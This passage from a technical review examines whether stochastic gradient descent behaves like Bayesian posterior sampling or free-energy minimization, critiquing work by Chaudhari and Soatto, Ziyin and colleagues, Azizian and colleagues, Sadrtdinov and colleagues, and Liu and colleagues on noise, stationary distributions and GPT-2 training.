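### Isotropic noise: descent on the free energy

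If $C=cI$ with $c$ constant, the current is $-\rho\nabla L-\tau\nabla\rho$, where $\tau=Tc$. It vanishes when $\rho$ is proportional to $e^{-L/\tau}$. This distribution also has the lowest value of the free-energy functional

$$F(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]-\tau H(\rho).$$

Physicists already knew that $F$ falls along every solution of this Fokker–Planck equation. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1999) proved the stronger result that the distribution moves at each moment in the direction of steepest descent of $F$, in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*.

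"Steepest" only has a meaning once one has chosen a distance between distributions. They use the Wasserstein distance. If one pictures a density as a heap of sand, the squared distance between two heaps is the smallest average squared distance that the grains must travel to turn one into the other. Their construction starts from a density $\rho_{k-1}$ and picks the next one, $\rho_k$, to minimize

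$$\tfrac12\,d(\rho_{k-1},\rho)^2+h\,F(\rho).$$

As the step $h$ shrinks to zero, the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation. Ordinary gradient descent has the same form, with a point $\theta$ in place of $\rho$, the usual distance in place of $d$ and the loss in place of $F$. Which functional the equation minimizes depends on the choice of distance. Jordan and colleagues point out that when the loss is constant, the same equation is also steepest descent on the integrated squared slope of the density, under a different distance.

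This result supports a Bayesian reading with few reservations, because the energy is the training loss and the stationary distribution is therefore the posterior, up to a temperature that depends on the learning rate. But the proof requires the drift to be the gradient of a fixed function and the noise to be equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Current work still uses this assumption to derive exact formulas. For example, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* proves free-energy minimization under the assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction along the sphere on which the normalized weights move.

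### The implicit potential

With anisotropic noise, $e^{-L/\tau}$ is in general not stationary at any temperature, so SGD can raise the free energy based on the loss. If many runs start out distributed as $e^{-L/\tau}$, their free energy at that $\tau$ is already at its minimum, and it rises when SGD moves them to a different distribution. In the valley with curvatures 1 and 10 and noise covariance equal to the Hessian, runs that start as exact posterior samples and train at the best-matching learning rate end with a free energy 0.55 nats higher than at the start.

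Chaudhari and Soatto recover a theorem by changing the energy term. They assume that the Fokker–Planck equation has exactly one stationary distribution $\rho^{ss}$, and define the implicit potential by

$$\Phi(\theta)=-T\log\rho^{ss}(\theta),$$

up to a constant, so that $\rho^{ss}$ is proportional to $e^{-\Phi/T}$. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$T\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^{ss})=\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Phi]-T H(\rho)+\text{constant}.$$

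They prove that this quantity falls steadily until $\rho$ reaches $\rho^{ss}$. The proof separates out the part of the motion that persists in the stationary state,

$$j=-\nabla L+C\,\nabla\Phi-T\,\nabla\cdot C,$$

which is the stationary current divided by the density. What remains of the Fokker–Planck equation describes a process that is in equilibrium at $\rho^{ss}$. That part lowers the functional at the rate $\int\rho\,(\nabla\psi)^\top C\,\nabla\psi\,d\theta$, with $\psi=\Phi+T\log\rho$. The rate cannot be negative because $C$ is a covariance matrix. The leftover force $j$ carries runs around and contributes nothing.

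For this last step, Chaudhari and Soatto assume that $j$ has zero divergence, motivating this with the second law of thermodynamics. The assumption is unnecessary here, because integrating by parts shows that the contribution of $j$ vanishes whenever $\nabla\cdot(j\rho^{ss})=0$, which only restates that $\rho^{ss}$ is stationary. The decrease therefore holds for any diffusion with a smooth, positive stationary density, and is less informative about SGD than it looks. Combined with stationarity, the assumption does imply that $j\cdot\nabla\Phi=0$, so the leftover force runs along the contours of $\Phi$.

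How does $\Phi$ relate to the loss? Suppose that $C$ is constant and $\Phi=L/c$ for some number $c$. Then $j=(C/c-I)\nabla L$. Because $j$ is perpendicular to $\nabla\Phi$, and hence to $\nabla L$,

$$\nabla L^\top C\,\nabla L=c\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2.$$

The noise variance along the gradient is therefore $c$ whichever way the gradient points. Around an ordinary minimum, the gradient points in every direction as position varies, so $C=cI$. Conversely, if $C=cI$, the density $e^{-L/(Tc)}$ makes the current vanish. The implicit potential therefore equals the loss, up to a constant factor, if and only if the noise is isotropic.

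Noise that varies from place to place also separates the two, even with a single parameter. There the stationary equation has the exact solution

$$\Phi(\theta)=\int\frac{L'(\theta)}{C(\theta)}\,d\theta+T\log C(\theta).$$

The peak of SGD's distribution lies where $L'=-TC'$, displaced from the minimum of the loss toward where the noise is smaller. The formula also contradicts Chaudhari and Soatto's conclusion that $\Phi$ does not depend on the learning rate or batch size, because its second term is proportional to $T$. This happens even though $j$ is zero here and their assumption holds.

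Chaudhari and Soatto describe the outcome as variational inference with a uniform prior and a loss that differs from the training loss. This is Bayesian only in form, because a posterior depends on the data through the likelihood. Two datasets that produce the same loss function therefore have the same posterior, but they can have different implicit potentials if their gradient noise differs.

### When the leftover force circulates

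Chaudhari and Soatto also state that $j$ is nonzero whenever the noise is anisotropic, which is too strong. For a quadratic loss with Hessian $A$ and constant noise (the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck case), $j$ vanishes if $A$ and $C$ share their eigenvectors, however unequal the noise strengths are. Circulation in the valley requires noise whose strongest direction is oblique to the valley's axes, so there is none when $C=A$.

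For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so that the noise is strongest along the diagonal. Solving for the stationary covariance gives

$$\Phi=\tfrac{1}{13}\big(4\theta_1^2-6\theta_1\theta_2+12\theta_2^2\big),\qquad j=\tfrac{1}{13}\big(-3\theta_1+12\theta_2,\;-4\theta_1+3\theta_2\big).$$

The contours of $\Phi$ are tilted ellipses, whereas those of the loss line up with the axes. The force $j$ pushes runs clockwise around these ellipses, and its divergence is $(-3+3)/13=0$. (For a quadratic loss with constant noise the divergence is always zero. In general, it is a real restriction.)

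The circulation is weak. Under $j$ alone, one lap would take about 13 units of time, but the pull of the loss brings a displaced run back toward the minimum within about one. A typical run never completes a lap and instead makes random excursions, slightly more of them clockwise than anticlockwise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, measures this distance from equilibrium by the entropy production rate, which reflects how easily one could tell a recording of the process from the same recording played backwards. In the example, the rate is a third of a nat per unit of time.

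This effect is much milder than the limit cycles in the title of Chaudhari and Soatto's paper, which argues that SGD's most likely trajectories are closed loops. In the quadratic case, though, the average path from a displaced point $\theta$ is $e^{-At}\theta$, which decays without oscillating because $A$ is symmetric. Their picture of SGD circling a saddle point comes from a constructed example with isotropic noise, in which they specify $\Phi$ and $j$ and add them to get the drift. That drift has a rotational part, so it is not the gradient of any loss, and SGD could not produce it. The $j$ in that example also has nonzero divergence.

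### How uneven the noise is

The measurements of the noise are more reliable. In 2017 Chaudhari and Soatto computed the full covariance matrix of the gradient for small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes. The convolutional networks had 13,338 and 26,982 weights, few enough to calculate the eigenvalues exactly. The rank of the covariance matrix was between 0.3 and 2 percent of the number of weights, and the nonzero eigenvalues varied greatly.

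These datasets contain 50,000 or more training images, which is more than the number of weights in the networks, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the low rank. However, Chaudhari and Soatto count an eigenvalue as zero when it is below the largest eigenvalue times the number of weights times the machine precision. For the smaller network in single precision, that cutoff is about 0.16 percent of the largest eigenvalue. The other 98 percent or more of directions may therefore have weak noise rather than none. Either way, the noise is very far from isotropic, and the implicit potential is not the loss.

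They also found nearly identical eigenvalues at 20, 40 and 100 percent of training and inferred that the noise is almost constant. But eigenvalues contain no information about direction, so the covariance could have rotated a good deal between these measurements.

The evidence for loops comes from their run of 100,000 epochs on shrunken images of digits. They discarded the first 1,000 epochs, then recorded the weights once per epoch at a fixed learning rate. Besides long correlations and slow periodic components, they found that the full gradient stayed large, falling only by about a factor of three over the rest of the run. They attribute the large gradient to $j$, which would hold SGD away from critical points. But the gradient was still shrinking, which suggests that the run had not become stationary. The network used batch normalization, so slow growth of the weights would shrink the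 gradient this way, and slow drift also produces long correlations and low-frequency motion. The run is therefore only weak evidence for closed loops.

Later theorists have generally accepted the broader point. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) attributes SGD's departure from Bayesian inference to anisotropic, position-dependent noise and a degenerate loss. It cites Chaudhari and Soatto, along with a 2023 paper by Kunin and colleagues, for circular currents.

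### A model in which SGD occupies a thin set

The definition of $\Phi$ assumes that SGD has a stationary distribution with a positive density. If some directions have no noise, even proving that a stationary distribution exists takes work. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* adds a little Gaussian noise to every step, finds a stationary distribution for the modified process, and lets the added noise shrink to zero. This proves that at least one stationary distribution exists, but it gives no rate of convergence and doesn't guarantee that the limit has a density.

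Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solve a model where it has none. In the simplest version, two parameters $u$ and $w$ multiply an input $x$ to predict $y$, with loss $(uwx-y)^2$ on each example. Multiplying $u$ by any positive number and dividing $w$ by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, which is called a rescaling symmetry. Every network with ReLU units (which output their input if positive and zero otherwise) has this symmetry between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

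They work in continuous time, but for this model one can check the effect on a single SGD step. Let $g$ be the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to the product $uw$. By the chain rule, SGD replaces $u$ by $u-\eta wg$ and $w$ by $w-\eta ug$. Squaring and subtracting, the terms linear in $g$ cancel, and

$$u_{t+1}^2-w_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2g_t^2)\,(u_t^2-w_t^2).$$

Unless the steps are very large, each one brings $u^2$ and $w^2$ closer together. Gradient descent on the full data stops doing this once it reaches a minimum, where $g=0$. With noisy labels, minibatch gradients never stay at zero, so SGD continues until $u^2=w^2$. Its long-run distribution therefore puts all its probability on the two lines $u=\pm w$. The posterior has positive density over the whole plane, but it gives these lines probability zero because they have no area. The KL divergence between the two distributions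 is therefore infinite in both directions.

Ziyin and colleagues compared SGD on this model with gradient descent plus isotropic Gaussian noise. After 500 steps, SGD had settled on the balanced lines and fluctuated mainly across the valley of equivalent solutions, while the runs with Gaussian noise were still spreading out along it. Given enough time, even very weak minibatch noise removes the imbalance completely, whereas a run without noise keeps whatever imbalance it has at a minimum. This contradicts the usual picture of minibatch noise as a small correction to gradient descent.

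They also find the stationary distribution of the product $v=uw$ exactly, and it shows a second departure from the posterior. Near zero, on the balanced line, the logarithm of $u$ grows at an average rate of

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[xy]-\frac{2\eta}{B}\operatorname{Var}[xy].$$

If $\eta/B$ is larger than $\mathbb{E}[xy]/\operatorname{Var}[xy]$, this rate is negative and both parameters shrink to zero, so the network learns nothing. For a standard normal input and $y=x$ plus label noise with standard deviation 10, the threshold is $1/102$. With a batch size of 1, SGD would collapse at learning rates above about 0.01. With enough data, the posterior would still concentrate around the correct value, $uw=1$.

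The infinite divergence means that the Bayesian reading fails for parameters. The network's predictions depend only on $v$, however, and how well the reading holds for functions is still a quantitative question. For runs that do not collapse, the KL divergence from SGD's distribution of $v$ to the posterior's is finite. The divergence in the opposite direction is still infinite, because the posterior gives a small probability to $v$ having the wrong sign, which never happens in the exact solution.

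The result is also specific to the minimal model, as Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge. For layers with many weights, they prove that the difference between the squared lengths of the two weight vectors, $\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert w\rVert^2$, has no random term in its equation of motion, and that SGD is biased towards a point where the gradient noise in the two layers is equal. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the noise did balance, but the lengths balanced only approximately. Even without a random term, the difference can still vary if it depends on other quantities that fluctuate, so the infinite divergence may not carry over to networks with many weights per layer.

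*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a more general analysis. It finds that irreversible training dynamics produce an effective force that breaks symmetries that stretch or shrink the parameters, such as rescaling, but leaves rotational symmetries intact.

### Which minimum does SGD visit most?

These results describe the shape of the distribution within one region. When the loss has several minima, the continuous-time equation poorly predicts how SGD divides its time among them, because the time the equation takes to reach its stationary distribution grows exponentially as the learning rate falls, far beyond the fixed time that the error bounds cover.

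Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, avoid the problem by analysing the discrete steps directly. They use large-deviation theory, which estimates the probability of rare events such as a long climb against the gradient. The method assigns every path through parameter space a cost, and SGD follows a given path with probability of about $e^{-\text{cost}/\eta}$. If the minibatch noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a run moving with velocity $v$ accumulates cost at the rate

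$$\frac{\lVert v+\nabla L\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Following the gradient downhill has zero action. The lowest-action way to climb is to retrace the downhill path in reverse, which has an action of $2/\sigma^2$ times the rise in loss.

They then treat each connected set of critical points (places where the gradient is zero) as a single state and find the cheapest path between every pair. The energy $E_i$ of a state is the total cost of the cheapest tree of transitions that leads to it from all the others. Their main theorem is that, for small $\eta$, the long-run share of time that SGD spends near state $i$ is proportional to

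$$e^{-E_i/\eta},$$

up to an arbitrarily small error in $E_i$. This is a Gibbs distribution over states, with the learning rate as temperature. Saddle points and maxima get exponentially less time than some minimum, and so does everything outside a fixed neighbourhood of the critical points.

With the isotropic noise above, $E_i=2L_i/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $L_i$ is the loss in state $i$. The lowest loss then has the lowest energy, in agreement with $e^{-L/\tau}$. Otherwise, the order can change. Suppose two valleys meet at a ridge. Valley 1 is one unit of loss deep and its noise has variance 1, and valley 2 is two units deep with noise of variance 4. Leaving the first costs $2\times1/1=2$, and leaving the second costs $2\times2/4=1$. SGD therefore spends about $e^{1/\eta}$ times longer in the shallower valley. At $\eta=0.1$ this is a factor of roughly 22,000. (It would take hundreds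 of millions of steps to see it, since one departure from the first valley takes on the order of $e^{20}$.)

Real networks may well have noise that varies like this. Azizian and colleagues cite experiments by Mori and colleagues in which the noise variance rose in proportion to the loss, a result that is hard to square with Chaudhari and Soatto's nearly constant noise. If the variance in some direction is $\sigma^2\lambda L$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature at the minimum, the cost of climbing from loss $L_0$ to $L_1$ is

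$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2\lambda}\log\frac{L_1}{L_0}.$$

The depth of a minimum then matters only logarithmically, so climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.1 is as hard as climbing from 0.1 to 1. Flatness matters more, because halving $\lambda$ doubles the difficulty of leaving.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss that grows without bound, finitely many connected sets of critical points, and noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The most restrictive condition for deep learning is that noise must act in every direction at every point. A network with more parameters than training examples violates this condition unless one adds noise by hand. The paper's simulation on a standard two-parameter test function matches the predicted distribution. However, all four minima have the same depth, so the simulation doesn't test whether SGD can spend more time near a shallower minimum than a deeper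 one.

Azizian and colleagues find that SGD stays near critical points, while Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that it may spend much of its time away from them. Both can hold, because the displacement that Chaudhari and Soatto calculate is proportional to $\eta/B$ and so disappears in the limit that Azizian and colleagues study. Neither result determines how large the displacement is at the learning rates practitioners use.

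For isotropic noise, the theorem is consistent with a Bayesian interpretation but can confirm only part of it, because it gives the exponent of each state's probability and omits any factor that does not change exponentially with $1/\eta$. Basin width, the source of the Occam factor in a posterior, enters through one of these omitted factors. When the noise varies, flat minima gain a large advantage in the exponent, for a reason unrelated to how much of the prior they occupy. SGD's preference for flat minima therefore does not by itself show that it samples from a posterior.

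## Do trained networks settle where a free energy is lowest?

In experiments on small image classifiers, SGD at a fixed learning rate behaved as the free-energy claim predicts, except in large networks at low learning rates, where it minimized the loss instead. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because SGD would produce the same results in valleys of the loss where it does not minimize the free energy. Most real training also ends before the weights as a whole could have settled into a stationary distribution.

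### Measuring loss and entropy

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues hypothesize that SGD minimizes a free energy $F=U-TS$, where the energy $U$ is the average training loss, $S$ is the entropy of the weights, and the temperature $T$ rises with the learning rate. Using the training loss as the energy avoids the implicit potential, which nobody can compute for a real network.

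In networks with normalization layers, the output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, so a step of a given length has less effect when the weights are large. The researchers therefore used networks whose trainable weights were all scale-invariant, and rescaled the whole weight vector to length 1 after every step. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 28 fixed learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and 1, with minibatches of 128. Each run lasted 1.6 million steps, or about 4,100 passes through the data. Networks with 64 channels could fit every training image, but those with 8 channels were too small to do so.

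A reliable estimate of entropy would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights $D$. Instead, the researchers took $N=1000$ positions along a run, connected each to its 50 nearest neighbours, and used the total length $L_k$ of the connections:

$$S=D\left(\log L_k-\frac{D-1}{D}\log N\right).$$

With $N$ fixed, a change in $S$ is $D$ times the change in the logarithm of the average distance between neighbours. The unknown additive constant in $S$ does not affect the temperature, which is defined as $dU/dS$.

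This is a crude measure of entropy. The average distance depends mostly on the directions in which the weights vary most, whereas doubling the spread in any direction adds the same amount to the true entropy. Also, if the positions are still correlated, a position's nearest neighbours will mostly be the ones just before and after it, so the estimate partly measures how fast SGD moves. That speed increases with the learning rate even if SGD explores no more widely.

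### Small and large networks

In the small networks, loss and entropy levelled off at all but the lowest learning rates, and both were higher at higher rates. As the learning rate rose from $1.8\times10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$, the temperature rose smoothly. The researchers left out lower rates, at which the runs had not settled, and higher ones, at which SGD's movement over the sphere was close to random. This left 18 of the 28 rates. Residual networks and CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

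The large networks behaved the same way at learning rates between $10^{-3}$ and $5.2\times10^{-3}$. At lower rates, their loss and entropy kept falling until the end of the run. Because there was no stationary state to measure, the researchers calculated the temperature, $dU/dS$, from the changes during each run. It decayed toward zero, where the free energy is just the loss.

They attribute the difference to the gradient noise, which vanishes at a minimum that fits every example. Suppose, for instance, that there is one parameter and that the loss on example $i$ is $\frac12h_i\theta^2$, so that every example has its minimum at zero. A step on that example multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h_i$. On average, each step therefore multiplies $\theta^2$ by

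$$1-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[h]+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ is less than $2\,\mathbb{E}[h]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$, SGD converges to the minimum and its distribution has zero width. Above this threshold, the average of $\theta^2$ grows until the quadratic approximation fails. The temperature can therefore change abruptly with the learning rate. If the examples had their minima in different places, their gradients would not all be zero at the overall minimum, and SGD would fluctuate at every learning rate.

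A simulation on an ordinary sphere illustrates both cases. The loss on each example is zero along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so SGD can fit two examples at once, and it reached a loss of $10^{-16}$. Three great circles generally have no common point, so SGD kept fluctuating when it was given three examples.

The 64-channel network only partly matches this explanation. Near a minimum that fits every example, the minibatch gradients should shrink in proportion to the full gradient. Instead, they shrank as roughly the 0.78th power of the full gradient, so the noise grew relative to the signal. With smaller training sets, the exponent approached 1. The zero temperature is thus extrapolated from a falling curve, and the noise could still level off at a small value.

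A temperature of zero also describes only one run. Runs from different starting points can converge to different minima, so the distribution across runs can remain broad even after each run has stopped fluctuating. The theorems about free energy concern the distribution across runs, but the experiment measures entropy along a single run.

### What the test could have refuted

The researchers choose the temperature $T$ at each learning rate so that the free energy is lowest there, and they acknowledge that this choice guarantees minimization. The hypothesis could still have failed if no such $T$ existed at some learning rate, or if $T$ did not rise with the rate. Because loss and entropy both rise with the learning rate, the hypothesis meets both conditions exactly when a graph of loss against entropy curves upward. Where the graph curved downward, no $T$ would make the observed point a minimum.

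Almost any theory of SGD predicts that the loss curves upward as a function of entropy. The estimated entropy is roughly $D$ times the logarithm of the distance between positions, so if the loss above its minimum grows as any positive power of that distance, it grows exponentially with entropy.

The quadratic valley with constant noise makes the problem explicit. There, the covariance of SGD's positions is proportional to $\eta$. By the balance equation of Mandt and colleagues, the average loss above the minimum is $\eta\operatorname{Tr}C/(4B)$, and the entropy of $d$ parameters is $\frac d2\log\eta$ plus a constant. Hence

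$$\frac{dU}{dS}=\frac{\eta}{2B}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Tr}C}{d}.$$

This temperature is positive and proportional to the learning rate no matter how uneven the noise is, so SGD always passes the test. But SGD minimizes the free energy only if the noise is isotropic. In the earlier valley with curvatures 1 and 10, the Gibbs distribution with the same average loss has 0.55 nats more entropy than SGD's distribution, so SGD's free energy is $0.55\,T$ above the minimum at every learning rate. The test doesn't detect this gap because it only compares SGD at different learning rates.

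A more demanding test would add isotropic noise to some runs and compare them with ordinary runs at the same average loss. If the runs with added noise had more entropy, ordinary SGD could not be minimizing the free energy. Varying the batch size would also help, since two distributions with the same loss and different entropies cannot both minimize the free energy. The experiments all used a batch size of 128.

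### A temperature calculated from the settings

In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues derived a formula for the temperature instead of fitting it. They assume that minibatch noise is Gaussian, that the loss is scale-invariant and that a stochastic differential equation approximates SGD. Their basic model also assumes that the noise is isotropic. For real networks, they replace isotropy with the weaker assumption that the noise's total variance is the same everywhere.

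The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is perpendicular to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step makes the vector longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. Let $r$ be the length of the vector, $\lambda$ the weight-decay coefficient and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the minibatch noise per direction when $r=1$. At length $r$, the variance is $\sigma^2/r^2$. Each step then adds about $\eta^2\sigma^2(d-1)/r^2$ to $r^2$ and removes $2\eta\lambda r^2$. The two balance when

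$$r^4=\frac{\eta\sigma^2(d-1)}{2\lambda}.$$

On the unit sphere, the temperature is $\eta\sigma^2/(2r^2)$. Substituting for $r$ gives

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}}.$$

If one calls $\lambda$ the pressure and $r^2/2$ the volume, pressure times volume equals $\frac{d-1}{2}T$, which has the form of the ideal gas law.

This formula is awkward for a Bayesian reading. Weight decay normally represents a Gaussian prior, but a prior on the length of the weights doesn't constrain the function if the length doesn't affect the output. In these networks, weight decay sets the temperature instead. If $\sigma^2$ stays the same, making $\lambda$ four times larger doubles $T$ and flattens the distribution over directions.

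The formula requires a measured value of $\sigma^2$. In a narrow residual network with 43,692 weights, $\sigma^2$ varied mainly with the product $\eta\lambda$. The calculated temperature doesn't always increase with the learning rate. At $\lambda=0.1$, it fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again at higher rates.

The predicted length $r$ matched the experiments closely except at large learning rates and weight decay, where the full gradient also lengthens the vector noticeably. Accounting for that lengthening improved the match. This supports the geometric argument, but the prediction does not depend on any free energy.

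The other test on networks is a Maxwell relation, a thermodynamic identity that connects changes in entropy to changes in the settings:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta}-\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\lambda}=\frac{d-1}{2}.$$

The largest errors at fixed learning rate ranged from 3 to 23.3 percent across four combinations of network and dataset. The relation follows from scale invariance alone, although the researchers present it as a test of the thermodynamic account. If the weights are multiplied by $c$, the learning rate is multiplied by $c^2$, and the weight decay is divided by $c^2$, then the gradient is $c$ times smaller, each step is $c$ times longer, and the direction of the weights follows exactly the same path. The stationary distribution is enlarged by $c$, so its entropy increases by $(d-1)\log c$. Differentiating with respect to $\log c$ gives the relation for any gradient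 noise. The errors therefore reflect how accurately entropy can be estimated in tens of thousands of dimensions, and perhaps how fully the runs had settled.

The researchers checked free-energy minimization directly only in a simulation with three weights, a simple loss and added isotropic noise, a case where the theory already guarantees it. They could not check it directly for networks because the energy in their theory is again the implicit potential.

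### Whether the weights ever stop drifting

All of this assumes that SGD reaches a stationary distribution. SGD takes longer to settle along flatter directions, so it may not settle along nearly flat ones during any practical run. A constant loss is weak evidence that it has settled, because movement in those directions barely changes the loss. A constant entropy estimate is also weak evidence if it uses only recent positions.

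Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, measured how far the weights move during training. In Brownian motion, the mean squared displacement is proportional to elapsed time. In a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, it grew faster than this early in training. After about 21,000 steps, it grew only as the 0.78th power of time (the match with the gradient exponent above is a coincidence), and this slower-than-linear growth continued in a run of 5,000 epochs. The pattern was similar at batch sizes from 128 to 1,024. At learning rates below 0.05, the phase of purely slower-than-linear growth did not appear within 500 epochs.

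Chen and colleagues attribute the fast phase to a loss surface that is rough at many scales, and the slow phase to flatter regions. (A later theory compares the slow movement to a fluid seeping through a porous medium.) An exponent below 1 is inconsistent with free Brownian motion, but it doesn't rule out a stationary distribution. In a quadratic valley, a run that has already reached its stationary distribution has mean squared displacement

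$$\sum_i 2\Sigma_{ii}\,\big(1-e^{-\eta a_i t}\big)$$

after $t$ steps, with the parameters measured along the valley's axes. The steep directions stop contributing first. If $C=A$, all the variances are equal. If the number of directions with curvature near $a$ also falls off as $a^{-1.78}$, the sum grows as $t^{0.78}$ over a wide range of times.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, also found that networks keep moving long after their performance has stopped improving, and that the distance they travel follows a power law. They attribute this to the interaction between the training settings, the gradient noise and the Hessian. Their equations can be solved exactly for linear regression, which does become stationary, and their predictions agreed with the behaviour of a residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The slow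 diffusion may therefore reflect a mixture of settled and unsettled directions, and the exponent alone is not enough to determine how many there are of each.

### Language models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, build this mixture into their model. They picture the loss as a river at the bottom of a steep valley,

$$L(x,y)=c(y)+\tfrac12a(y)\,x^2.$$

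The weights bounce quickly across the valley, in $x$, while drifting slowly down the river, in $y$. Only the motion in $x$ reaches equilibrium. For SGD with noise variance $\sigma_g^2$, this motion adds $\eta\sigma_g^2/4$ to the average loss, regardless of the valley's curvature.

They tested the model on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained with Adam for 10,000 steps. The learning rate rose, stayed at $6\times10^{-4}$ for 7,000 steps, then fell over the last 1,000 to a final value $\eta_{\min}$. For the larger values of $\eta_{\min}$, the final validation loss was close to $3.145+110\,\eta_{\min}$, which is linear, as predicted. From the slope, they infer about 5 million valley directions, or 4 percent of the parameters. This estimate is rough because it uses a formula for an optimizer that keeps only the sign of each gradient component, a special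 case of Adam without its running averages. Any effective temperature would also depend on the noise differently than it does in SGD.

If this picture is right, most directions of the model never reach equilibrium, and those that do can lose it when the learning rate $\eta$ falls. After a sudden drop in the rate, the extra loss approaches its new equilibrium value as $e^{-2a\eta t}$, so a lower rate makes the approach slower. In the experiment, the best final learning rate was about $5\times10^{-5}$, not zero. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rate decaying too fast for the valley directions to stay in equilibrium. The final distribution of such a run depends on its learning rate schedule as well as its final temperature.

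A free energy can still describe the slow drift. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) takes the same landscape, assumes isotropic noise with temperature $\eta$, and averages over the fast direction. The river then has the effective energy

$$F_\eta(y)=c(y)+\frac{\eta}{2}\log a(y).$$

The second term pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley, for the same reason that a wide basin holds more of a posterior's probability. It does so even where the loss along the valley floor falls in the opposite direction.

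To look for this push in GPT-2, Liu and colleagues compared runs whose learning rates added up to the same total over all steps but differed in the main phase. Without the push, the runs should make the same progress down the river. Their losses were nearly equal but slightly lower at smaller rates, which suggests that the valley narrows a little downstream. So the entropy term had little influence on the drift, at least in these short runs. Liu and colleagues expect that it could matter more later in training if the valleys become sharper.

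Language models also usually see most of their training text only once. Each minibatch is new, so the gradient noise does not vanish as it does in a network that has memorized its training set. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* groups many large foundation models with its small networks because both are too small to memorize their data. But single-pass training has no fixed dataset, so there is no fixed posterior for SGD's stationary distribution to match. The posterior narrows with each new example, while SGD's distribution stays equally wide if the learning rate is constant.

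Lowering the learning rate during training can make the distribution narrow as fast as the posterior does. For one valley direction, Liu and colleagues derive the schedule that reduces the loss fastest. This schedule makes $1/\operatorname{Var}(x)$ grow by $a^2/\sigma_g^2$ per step. If the statistical model is correct, $\sigma_g^2$ is close to $a/B$, so $1/\operatorname{Var}(x)$ grows by $a$ per example, as it does for the posterior. Across runs on fresh data, the final weights then scatter around the best value with the posterior's width. This requires a learning rate close to $1/(at)$ at step $t$, so a single schedule can match the posterior only in directions with the same curvature.

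## Do independently trained networks find functions as often as the posterior predicts?

On small classification tasks with thousands of training examples, independently trained networks find functions roughly as often as the posterior predicts. The patterns of answers that SGD produces most often are also the most probable under the posterior. With a few dozen examples, SGD finds much better networks than a typical posterior draw. These comparisons concern the functions that many separate runs compute, so they don't depend on whether the weights of any one run settle, and a match would not show that a single run samples anything.

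### Two probabilities for a function

A classifier's weights determine a function, a rule that gives each input a label, and many settings of the weights express the same function. If one draws the weights $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$, the probability of getting the function $f$ is

$$P(f)=\int \mathbf 1[\theta\text{ expresses }f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Now keep only the draws that label every example in the training set $S$ correctly. Functions that make a training error drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights:

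$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},\qquad P(S)=\sum_{f\text{ fits }S}P(f).$$

If only two functions fit the data and their prior probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The corresponding quantity for SGD averages over the distribution $p_0$ of starting weights:

$$P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid S)=\int \Pr(\text{SGD started at }\theta_0\text{ ends on }f)\;p_0(\theta_0)\,d\theta_0.$$

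Comparing functions removes some of the differences found earlier, such as the balancing of weights in the model of Ziyin and colleagues.

This posterior is also simpler than the earlier ones, because its likelihood is 1 if the function fits and 0 if it doesn't. Raising 0 or 1 to the power $1/T$ leaves it unchanged, so the tempered posterior is the same at every temperature. A match with $P_B$ therefore can't be used to infer SGD's effective temperature.

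### A million runs on handwritten digits

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made an early comparison on small Boolean problems. Two variants of SGD found functions about as often as the posterior predicted, though there were some possible signs of divergence. Mingard and colleagues then made the comparison on standard datasets.

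In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They estimated $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ from a million training runs.

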